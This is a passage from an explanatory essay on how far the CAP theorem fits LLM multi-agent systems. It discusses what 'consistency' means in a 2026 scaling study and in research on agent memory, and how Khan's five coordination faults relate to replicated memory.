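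The resemblance is loose. The trilemma has no replicas or messages, and Venugopal offers it only as an analogy. When West has to decide whether to sign, East has the right answer but can't deliver it, whereas the scholarship question may have no right answer until somebody chooses a criterion. The trilemma's conflict also follows almost directly from its definitions. Freedom from bias forbids the model to pick either student without a stated reason, and decisiveness requires it to pick one, so the two conflict even without correctness. The proof of the CAP theorem also needs two runs that look the same to West.

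"Consistency" can mislead in a similar way. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean solving the same task in every run. The paper tested teams of one to seven agents on computer-administration and programming tasks. Of the tasks that a team solved at least once, it solved only 5 to 46 per cent every time. A lone agent using GPT-5 mini scored 42 per cent, although it had no other agents to disagree with. The measure therefore shows how reliable a system is, not whether its parts agree about shared state. The agents in these teams also worked one after another, so they couldn't overwrite each other's work at the same moment.

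The CAP theorem applies when a team keeps copies of its memory in several places. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, applies it this way and argues that designers must decide how much consistency each set of copies needs. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* calls consistency the most pressing open problem for such memories.

Of the five faults Khan lists, the CAP theorem addresses only one, in which two agents read different values of the same record at the same time. This fault requires more than one copy of the record. The other four can occur with a single shared memory and a perfect network: stale generation, planning to use a tool that somebody removes in the meantime, keeping work based on a step since cancelled, and carrying out actions in the wrong order.
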